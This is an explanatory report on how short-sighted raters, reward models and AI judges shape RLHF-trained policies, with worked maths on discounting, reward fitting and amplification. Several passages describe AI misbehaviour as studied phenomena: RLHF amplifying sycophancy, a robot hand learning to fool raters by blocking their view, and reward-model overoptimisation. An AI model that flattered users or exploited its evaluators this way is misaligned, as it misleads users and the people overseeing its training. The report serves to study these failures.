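# How short-sighted evaluators shape policies trained by reinforcement learning from feedback

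## What is a short-sighted evaluator, and how does its judgment reach the policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system, usually a large language model, on people's judgments of its output. People compare samples of the output, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce output that the reward model scores highly. The standard form of the method comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games. Most people first saw its results in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Developers now often use a language model as the judge, so this report uses "evaluator" for any source of the training score, whether a human rater, a learned reward model or an AI judge.

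An evaluator is short-sighted, or myopic, when its score gives too little weight to consequences that arrive after the behaviour it judges. A rater who marks a chatbot's advice about a debt a minute after reading it knows whether the advice sounded clear and kind, but has to guess whether the debt will shrink. If the rater guesses carelessly, or isn't asked to guess, the score leaves out what mattered most to the user. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem as training for "human approval instead of human benefit". How much weight is too little depends on the system's purpose, since a financial adviser's answers have many more later consequences than a spelling corrector's.

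### Rewards, returns and discounting

At each step in reinforcement learning, a system faces a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a simple example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt, the action is the response, and the policy is the language model.

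One action can affect many later rewards, so training aims at their sum, which shrinks each reward according to its delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls such an agent completely "myopic". At γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes. In between, the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives a rough horizon of 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less the further away they are. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35 per cent of its value. The horizon grows quickly as γ nears 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that moving from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10 per cent.

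A chatbot might choose between two answers. Answer A, such as some reassurance, is worth 1 now and nothing afterwards. Answer B, such as a plan that takes five days to pay off, is worth nothing now and 3 after five steps. With a discount factor of γ, the present value of B is 3γ⁵, which exceeds 1 only if γ is greater than about 0.80. B is therefore the better answer at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 1.77, but not at γ = 0.7, where it is worth 0.50. An evaluator that looks fewer than five steps ahead doesn't count the 3 points, so it prefers A at every γ, including γ = 1.

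Modelling a human rater with a discount factor γ is a convenience. Pitis notes that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor is a suitable model of human preferences. People can also neglect late consequences for reasons that can't be represented by a single number, most obviously because they never saw those consequences.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The usual recipe has three stages and starts from a model that already follows instructions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

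The first stage collects comparisons. Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. In the second stage developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a theory of choice in which the rater perceives the value of each response plus some random noise, and picks the higher one. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

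The short-sighted evaluator values A at 1 and B at 0, so by the formula it picks A in 73 per cent of comparisons. A reward model that fits those labels perfectly scores A one point higher than B. An evaluator with γ = 0.9 that sees all five steps clearly would value B 0.77 points higher than A and pick it 68 per cent of the time. The reward model's one-point gap accurately reflects the short-sighted evaluator's labels, so hiring more raters who are equally short-sighted, or fitting a larger network, would only reproduce that gap more exactly.

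The third stage trains the policy π to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average score − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities in π have moved away from it. Casper and colleagues report that without the KL penalty, language models trained by reinforcement learning often end up writing nonsense. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the policy moves further in pursuit of score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the objective this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Zeng and colleagues and Lambert instead put β in front of the penalty, so a larger β holds the policy closer to its start. Under either convention, the best policy is the starting policy with its responses reweighted exponentially by their scores.

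Developers can replace several parts of this chain. An AI judge can make the comparisons instead of a person or, as Murphy describes, give the reward directly, in which case there is no separate reward model to fit. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from a known answer or a set of unit tests. A process reward model scores each intermediate step of an attempt, while an outcome reward model scores only the final result. None of these substitutions by itself gives the evaluator more information about later consequences. An AI judge that reads the same prompt and the same two responses has no more information about what will happen next week than the rater had, and a unit test that passes today doesn't measure how the code will affect the people who have to maintain it.

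### Four horizons

The word "horizon" can refer to four separate settings in this chain, and any one of them can be long while another is short.

An evaluator can be short-sighted because of which consequences it weighs or how much behaviour it sees. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short segments of play. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes their model, in which the probability of a preference depends on the reward summed over the segment. That sum excludes anything that happens after the segment ends. Methods differ in what they ask raters to compare. Pitis lists single actions, partial trajectories, complete trajectories and whole policies, and observes that even with a complete trajectory it is unclear whether the rater should judge the quality of the actions or the outcome. Budgets can also limit how much evaluators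 see. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between the efficiency and quality of feedback and the inclusion of long conversations, and expect it to make RLHF less effective in long conversations.

An evaluator can consider effects beyond what it is shown, or ignore part of what it is shown. A doctor who reads a single prescription may think of side effects months away, while a rater shown a forty-turn conversation may grade only the last reply. Still, it is hard to score what one cannot see. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not judge depth and so could not tell the difference. A short-sighted evaluator has a similar difficulty with effects that come later.

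The remaining two settings belong to the training algorithm. The learner's γ fixes how far back from a reward the credit for it reaches; if that reach is too short, the learner is myopic, whatever the evaluator does. The end of the episode fixes which rewards exist for the learner at all. In the A/B example each of the four, when cut short, is enough to turn the choice round:

| What is cut short | Setting | Value of A | Value of B |
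|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | γ = 0.9, all five steps in view | 1 | 1.77 |
| Consequences the evaluator weighs | It ignores everything after step three | 1 | 0 |
| Behaviour the evaluator sees | The clip ends at step three, and it scores only the clip | 1 | 0 |
| The learner's credit | γ = 0.7 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The episode | Training stops counting at step three | 1 | 0 |

The resulting policy looks the same in all four cases, but the fixes differ. Raising the learner's γ from 0.7 to 0.9 makes it choose B if its discounting was at fault, but not if the evaluator never awarded the 3 points.

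In ordinary chatbot training, as Lambert describes it, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, the response does not determine the next prompt, and implementations usually set γ = 1. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the score arrives after the last token. The purpose of setting γ = 1 is to let every token share fully in that score, not to make the policy far-sighted in general. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 500-token response would receive less than 1 per cent of the score.

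So the learner does not discount later rewards, but it sums rewards only up to the end of the response. The user's next message and the next day's events come after that, so they can affect training only if the evaluator has already accounted for them in the score. Murphy classes this set-up as a contextual bandit, a problem in which an action earns a reward and has no effect on the next state. If a rater scores A at 1 and B at 0, training favours A. If the rater instead foresees B's later benefit and scores B at 3, training favours B, even though the learner and its γ are unchanged.

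### Transfer, amplification and escape

Suppose the starting model gives answer A in 40 per cent of cases, while the evaluator picks A in 73 per cent of comparisons. If training raises the policy's rate to 60 per cent, the evaluator's short-sightedness has transferred to the policy, because the policy now gives A, the answer the evaluator favours, more often than the starting model did. If training raises the rate to 90 per cent, the policy chooses A more often than the evaluator does, which is amplification. Shapira and colleagues use "amplification" more broadly, for any rise over the starting model, so they would apply it to both outcomes.

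A short-sighted evaluator need not produce either. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their central theorem covers any behaviour measurable in a response. Training increases the behaviour exactly when it correlates with high scores among the starting model's responses (formally, when it has a positive covariance with e^βr). An evaluator can ignore the future entirely without its scores meeting that condition. Far-sighted answers may score higher because they are also clearer and better argued, and on many questions the answer that looks best now is also the best one later.

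The size of the shift also depends on how often the starting model shows the behaviour. When a behaviour is either present or absent, one factor in the theorem's formula for the shift is p(1−p), where p is the behaviour's starting rate. This factor is 0.24 if the starting model gives the short-sighted answer, A, in 40 per cent of cases, but about 0.01 if it gives A in 1 per cent, so training tends to shift a model less when it rarely gives that answer. This protection weakens as the pressure β grows, because a rare response with an extremely high score can come to dominate.

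How often a policy escapes in practice is an empirical question. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy and found that reward gaps were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tested. Sycophancy is a different fault from neglect of the future, but raters who reward whatever pleases them when they read it could easily encourage both.

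## Are human raters and AI judges in fact short-sighted?

Some human raters and AI judges are short-sighted, but few researchers have measured this directly, and most of the evidence concerns related questions, such as how people choose between sums of money. Evaluators can neglect a later consequence because they never see it, cannot predict it, or know about it but give it little weight because it comes late.

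The rater of the debt advice hasn't seen next year's balance, but might predict it if they understand interest rates well. A rater who knows exactly what the balance will be and still prefers the more soothing answer is discounting the future.

Different experiments would separate these causes. If the rater changes the score after learning what happened to the debt, the rater lacked that information when giving the first score. To find out whether the rater could have predicted the result, the experimenter also has to ask for a forecast and check it. To detect discounting, the experimenter has to tell the rater the outcomes of both answers and vary only their dates. A rater who prefers the repayment plan if it pays off tomorrow, but the reassurance if the same plan pays off next year, is discounting, and more information wouldn't change that preference.

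### How people discount

Behavioural research has overwhelmingly found that people discount hyperbolically, according to Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*. A reward that arrives after a delay t gets the weight

1 / (1 + kt)

instead of γᵗ, the weight in the usual return. A larger k means a more short-sighted person. For choices about money, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, put the human figure at about 0.013 per day, at which a payment loses half its value if it is 77 days away.

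Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds merely because time passes. Suppose a person with k = 0.013 can have $50 on a certain date or $80 sixty days after it:

| Days until the $50 is due | Present value of the $50 | Present value of the $80 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $28.09 | $31.25 | $80 |
| 30 | $35.97 | $36.87 | $80 |
| 10 | $44.25 | $41.88 | $50 |
| 0 | $50.00 | $44.94 | $50 |

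The preference flips about 23 days before the first payment. Sixty extra days add little to a wait that is already long, but they are most of the wait when the first payment is close. A fixed γ can't produce this reversal, because both payments lose the same fraction of their value with each day of delay. At γ = 0.99 per day, the $80 is worth about an eighth less than the $50 however far off the payments are. A hyperbolic rater might therefore endorse advice to start saving next month but give the same advice a lower rating when the saving has to start today. Inferring what such a person really values from these choices is a separate problem.

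These findings are weak evidence about raters of AI output. Most of the studies concern one-off decisions, as Moore and colleagues point out. The participants were also choosing for themselves, whereas a rater who judges advice for a stranger gives up nothing by recommending patience.

Apparent impatience can also come from doubt that a reward will arrive. Moore and colleagues recount a result from 1998 that treats the discount weight as the probability that a promised reward survives until its date. If the risk of losing it is constant and known, the weight is γᵗ. If the person doesn't know the risk but treats it as exponentially distributed with mean k, averaging over the possible risks gives exactly 1/(1 + kt). On this account, a hyperbolic discounter may care about the future as much as anyone but be unsure that the reward will come, which would make the problem one of prediction. To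 rule this out, an experiment on raters would have to guarantee the later outcomes.

### Do raters look past the end of a clip?

When raters compare short clips of behaviour, the usual formula for their choices, which Christiano and colleagues used, counts only the sum of rewards within each clip, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

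regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

where V* is the return that the best possible policy would earn from a given state.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of raters would pick the first. Knox and colleagues also describe a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. Because the clip leaves out the crash, its partial return is higher than that of a clip in which a car escapes with a scrape.

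The partial return model therefore implies myopia. By contrast, a rater who follows regret considers how good the vehicle's position is at the end of the clip, and so takes the whole future into account.

To test whether partial return or regret better predicts human preferences, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Subjects earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two for each ordinary move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions gave these points as dollars. Subjects practised driving the van, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. Partial return had a cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing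 (lower is better). Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

Regret predicts people's choices only modestly better than partial return does. These losses correspond to giving the choices people actually made a typical probability of 57 per cent under regret and 54 per cent under partial return. Still, the subjects clearly looked past the end of the clip, so they were less short-sighted than implied by partial return, the formula developers had been using to interpret human preferences. But the subjects knew the rewards and had practised in a small world without chance events. A person rating medical or financial advice has none of these advantages.

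### What evaluators see and what they can work out

Most evidence on AI judges concerns missing information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the judge, its instructions and the scoring the same and varied only whether the judge saw the source material that an answer was meant to respect. In one case, a system had read three passages on the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that they didn't give it. Shown only the reply, the judge found nothing wrong in three runs. Shown the passages as well, it pointed to a price range in the first one. On a benchmark of such checks, three judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The gap remained even for the most expensive judge, which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

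People have the same difficulty. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between simulated customers and AI agents for shops and airlines. Of the conversations that the raters found satisfying, 57.5 per cent had failed at the customer's task, almost the same as the 57.3 per cent in the whole sample. An AI judge given the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the booking or order system scored a successful conversation above a failed one 73 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for a judge given only the dialogue. However, one judge was told to grade whether the task was resolved and the other how the conversation felt, so the difference can't be attributed to the extra information alone. Among the deliberately weakened agents, people gave the highest mark, 4.6 out of 7, to a set that stopped partway through the task and achieved nothing.

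Neither study involves delay, since the source passages already existed and the customer's task had already failed when the conversation ended. A judge also can't see a consequence that arrives next month, but nobody can supply that in advance. The closest substitute is to simulate it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), a simulated user answers the chatbot's clarifying question, and the label depends on whether the next reply gives the answer the user wanted. A clarifying question can then earn credit for the better answer it leads to. Other designs deliberately hide later events from the judge. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) marks each step of an agent's work without seeing any later step, because a judge monitoring agents live couldn't see later steps either.

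A judge with full information about the present may still fail to predict what will follow from it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that AI judges of code give too much credit for tidy names and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that they could find only by reasoning about what the code will do when it runs.

The closest test against a delayed outcome comes from primary schools. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the models' rankings with those of trained observers and with value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils progressed over the school year beyond what their earlier results predicted. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Models that agreed more with the observers did not predict pupils'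 learning any better, and in many cases their ratings were negatively correlated with it. Models with extra reasoning did no better, and pooling the votes of several models often made the results worse.

That result weakens the case for using a consensus of AI judges as a proxy for long-term benefit. But the models had to apply a rubric for good teaching rather than forecast the pupils' progress, so the study didn't quite test foresight. Value-added scores are also noisy, as Hardy and Kim stress, and a transcript of part of a lesson leaves out much of what happened in the room.

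Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbot replies give some evidence about human users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was lower in conversations with signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, and those signs often included regret. People may well approve at first and change their minds after they have acted. But this comparison is between different conversations, and only some users press the buttons. The RLHS study tests for such a change of mind directly by comparing immediate ratings with hindsight feedback.

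### The time preferences of language models

Researchers have also given language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure human discounting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found values of k below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human figure. At k = 0.005, $80 in sixty days is worth about $62 today, so a model would choose it over $50 now. Earlier models gave the opposite result. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted more steeply than people do, and GPT-3.5's choices in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) implied that a dollar a year away was worth 31 to 37 cents.

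These numbers probably do not measure anything stable. A consistent chooser becomes more willing to wait as the bonus for waiting grows, and less willing as the delay grows, but most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not show this pattern. Instructions also matter. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think of the future. A developer could perhaps make an AI judge more patient just by asking, but other prompts might just as easily make it less patient.

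Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can take a deadline into account. They offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small open model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly depending on which option was listed first. Frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose coherently in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

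The evidence so far concerns models choosing between payments. A judge's task is slightly different because it decides on someone else's behalf. *EconEvals* (2025) comes closer to that task. It tells the model that it is choosing for a user, offers $100 now or another sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, and calculates the interest rate implied by the model's choices. But the question states the later reward. A judge that would wait for a larger payment may still mark down a sound repayment plan because the plan doesn't state what it will be worth in a year. The missing experiment would give an AI judge pairs of answers with their outcomes attached and vary only when those outcomes occur.

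### What momentary ratings miss

The broadest case against momentary ratings comes from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers treat what users prefer in the moment as a guide to what will be good for them over time, and that the two can come apart in four areas of life:

- **Thinking.** Handing over mental work saves effort at once, but skills may fade without practice. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise.
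- **Relationships.** A companion that always agrees is pleasant to talk to. Flattering replies can also make people less willing to accept their share of the blame for a quarrel and repair it.
- **Emotions.** Comfort is immediate, while dependence on the source of comfort builds up over many conversations.
- **Identity and agency.** Guidance can give users confidence now and weaken their trust in their own judgement later.

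They add effects on society as a whole, such as a decline in shared knowledge if people stop working things out for themselves. A rater with perfect foresight about one user would still miss these effects, so there is a question of whose interests the score should cover as well as how far ahead it should look.

The paper synthesises other people's research and doesn't isolate training on short-term ratings as the cause. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours such training encourages are not the only drivers of these harms, and that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to a model's behaviour because so much else happens in users' lives. The example of the cancer specialists shows the difficulty, because doctors could lose skills to any tool that does part of their work reliably, even if its developers never collected ratings. To attribute the harms to the evaluator, researchers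 would need to train two versions of the same model, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings that took account of later effects, and follow the users of both.

A good reply to the whole argument is that people often like what is good for them. A clear explanation, for example, is satisfying to read and useful afterwards. Denton and colleagues accept that short-term and long-term goals can reinforce each other, and cite evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness in some users. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) found that students who sent more messages to an AI tutor during a mathematics session did more correct practice, and those who did more correct practice gained more on the test. These are correlations within one-hour sessions, and the test came straight afterwards, but they are consistent with the reply.

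Ratings can also be unrelated to later benefit, which is roughly what Bodhwani and colleagues found for satisfaction and success. If the same held among different answers to a single prompt, training on satisfaction would neither raise nor lower the policy's success rate, since by Shapira and colleagues' theorem training raises a behaviour only when that behaviour correlates with high scores. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports a similar result. In 100 conversations between ChatGPT and students on Korean university writing courses, none of four automated measures of how well the conversation served learning correlated significantly with the students' satisfaction. A sample of 100 could easily miss a weak correlation in either direction, and the measures were based on the text of the conversations, with no later test of what the students had learned.

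Tutoring should be one of the easier settings for checking whether evaluators are short-sighted, because schools already test what pupils remember. But Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited the research on language-model tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found many evaluations of teaching style, far fewer of what students learned, and the fewest of whether the learning lasted or carried over to new problems.

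## How does training turn a small evaluator bias into a large policy bias?

A slight preference among raters for short-sighted answers can produce a policy that gives such answers most of the time, because developers train the policy to score highly, not to match how often raters chose each answer. Suppose raters pick the reassuring answer A over the repayment plan B in 55 of 100 comparisons. A policy that copied the raters would give A 55 per cent of the time, but one that only maximised its score would always give A, because A scores slightly higher. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy somewhere between its starting behaviour and that extreme.

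### The exponential weight

If the policy can take any form, the training objective, average score − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀), has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here y is a response, r(y) is its score, and Z is the starting model's average value of e^βr, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result back into the objective. The objective becomes

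(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Shapira and colleagues build their theorems on this formula.

Z cancels when we compare two responses, which leaves a simpler rule:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(β × score gap)

The Bradley–Terry formula makes e^gap equal to the raters' odds of choosing A, so training multiplies the policy's starting odds by the raters' odds raised to the power β. A policy that starts at 50–50 and trains at β = 1 ends up giving A exactly as often as the raters choose it, and any larger β exaggerates their preference.

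With raters split 55–45, the score gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the starting model gives A 20 per cent of the time, the trained policy gives it at these rates:

| β | Raters prefer A, 55–45 | Raters prefer B, 55–45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% |

At β = 10, the odds of A rise by a factor of 7.4. Training transfers the raters' bias to the policy at any β above 0, and amplifies it above about β = 8. The last column shows that the same mechanism can favour far-sighted answers just as strongly. When raters' preference for A rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the policy goes from giving A 3 per cent of the time to giving it 65 per cent of the time.

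A β of 10 isn't extreme. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty that corresponds to β = 50. But a value of β means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. The table also shows the ideal policy, which training moves toward but usually stops before reaching.

A bias can have a large effect even if it affects only some labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters under psychological strain, who might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. They propose a way to audit preference data for this bias but have no measurements yet, so their numbers are illustrative. If strain affects 20 per cent of the labels and shifts those choices by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves from 50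 to 53 per cent. The resulting score gap of 0.12 is enough to multiply the odds by 3.3 at β = 10.

Shared working conditions also make a bias harder to detect. If raters in groups of 200 have a modest correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 gives only as much information as 48 independent raters. The size of the bias stays the same, but the estimate gets much noisier. Raters could easily share evaluator myopia, since those on one project tend to have the same guidelines and few minutes per item.

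### When a behaviour spreads

Real responses vary in many ways at once, and their scores vary too. The covariance condition described earlier still decides whether a behaviour spreads, and Shapira and colleagues' first theorem also gives the size of the shift. Let g be 1 for a response that shows some behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

rate after training − rate before = Cov(g, e^βr) / Z

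with the covariance running over the starting model's responses. For a behaviour with starting rate p, the right-hand side equals

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of the responses that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. In the example, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, and the formula gives a rise of 45 points, from 20 to 65 per cent.

The second theorem shows that under weak pressure, the shift is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the difference in average score. In the example, this formula predicts a rise of 3.2 points at β = 1, where the exact rise is 3.4, and a rise of 32 points at β = 10, where the exact rise is 45. Average scores therefore predict the shift well only when pressure is weak.

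Developers can also apply pressure without any further training, by drawing N responses from the starting model and returning the one with the highest score. For this method, best-of-N, the third theorem gives

rate after selection − rate before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. At N = 16, a response better than 99 per cent of the others becomes about 14 times as likely to reach the user, while a middling one almost never does. Only the ranking matters here, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect. If every A scored slightly above every B, best-of-4 would return A whenever at least one of the four draws was an A, which is 59 per cent of the time from a starting rate of 20. Best-of-16 would return A 97 per cent of the time. The effect is weaker if scores vary a lot among the As and among the Bs, because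 a small gap then changes few of the rankings.

These theorems are about sycophancy, so applying them to short-sighted answers is an inference. The algebra is the same, but showing that reward models score short-sighted answers higher requires separate evidence.

### When the bias fades or reverses

If a model almost never gives short-sighted answers, the factor p(1 − p) keeps the absolute increase in their rate small, but the relative increase can still be large. At β = 10, a starting rate of 0.1 per cent rises to 0.7 per cent, a sevenfold increase that could matter to a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day.

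A strong penalty also keeps the bias small, as the row for β = 1 shows, but it equally limits the benefits of training.

Other qualities can outweigh the bias too. Suppose the far-sighted answers are usually clearer, and raters give 0.30 points for that clarity. B then leads by 0.10 points overall, and at β = 10 the rate of A falls from 20 to 8 per cent. A developer who checked only whether training had increased short-sighted answers would find nothing wrong. Yet without the raters' bias the rate would have fallen to about 1 per cent, so the bias still made short-sighted answers several times as common.

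Hard training can also reverse the direction of the shift, because rare responses with extreme scores come to dominate the average of e^βr. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple counterexample, which is easy to adapt. Suppose far-sighted answers always score 1. Short-sighted answers score 0 in 99 cases out of 100, but one in a hundred is so charming that it scores 3. The starting model gives short-sighted answers 20 per cent of the time, and the charming kind only 0.2 per cent of the time:

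| β | Share of short-sighted answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 98% |

At β = 1, training appears to fix the problem. By β = 5, nearly every answer is short-sighted, and nearly all are of the otherwise rare charming kind. A trial run at low β would have misled the developer about the results at high β.

Very low scores can be just as misleading. Suppose that nine in ten short-sighted answers win 60 per cent of their comparisons with far-sighted ones, while the tenth is so reckless that it wins only 1 per cent. Short-sighted answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average score is 0.09 below that of far-sighted answers, because the reward model gives the reckless ones a very low score to match their near-certain losses. Extremely weak training would make the policy slightly less short-sighted. Stronger training would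 first remove the reckless answers and then make the other short-sighted answers more common. At β = 10, the share of short-sighted answers would rise from 20 to 93 per cent.

### How common are the gaps?

Shapira and colleagues measured how often three public reward models score sycophantic responses higher than corrections. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and each reward model scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

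On most prompts the scores favoured the correction over agreement, so optimisation should make the policy less sycophantic there. When the researchers applied best-of-N to a different model, sycophancy did fall as N increased on those prompts, but it rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher. A version of that model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

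The 30–40 per cent figure is less certain than the direction of the shift. The model was told to support the user when it wrote the agreeing responses, and to be accurate when it wrote the corrections. So, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, the reward models may have scored the agreeing responses higher partly because of their encouraging style rather than the agreement itself. Their reward models are also small compared with those that companies use.

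Sycophancy and short-sightedness may have a common cause. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. To measure a reward model's bias toward short-sighted answers, researchers could write short-sighted and far-sighted answers to the same prompts, in the same style, and count how often the model scores the short-sighted ones higher.

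### Two kinds of error in the score

The reward model also makes errors of its own, which the discussion so far has ignored, and optimisation magnifies these too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

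The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger reward models allowed higher peaks. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. In their set-up, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

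Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller model's score were the gold score plus such errors, the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the score being optimised. The reward model must also be systematically wrong in some regions, or its errors must include more extreme values, like the charming answers above.

Later work found the same curve in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

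These studies measure how far the policy falls short of the raters' own standard, and any short-sightedness in the raters would be part of that standard. If the gold model had been short-sighted, its score would have risen as the policy became more short-sighted, and the graph would not have shown a problem. A developer who stopped training when the raters' approval peaked could avoid over-optimisation and still amplify the raters' short-sightedness.

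More data helps with only one of these errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, and K, the KL divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. It grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Letting K grow much beyond log M therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. In tests on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Logarithms grow slowly, so increasing the data from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 11 per cent.

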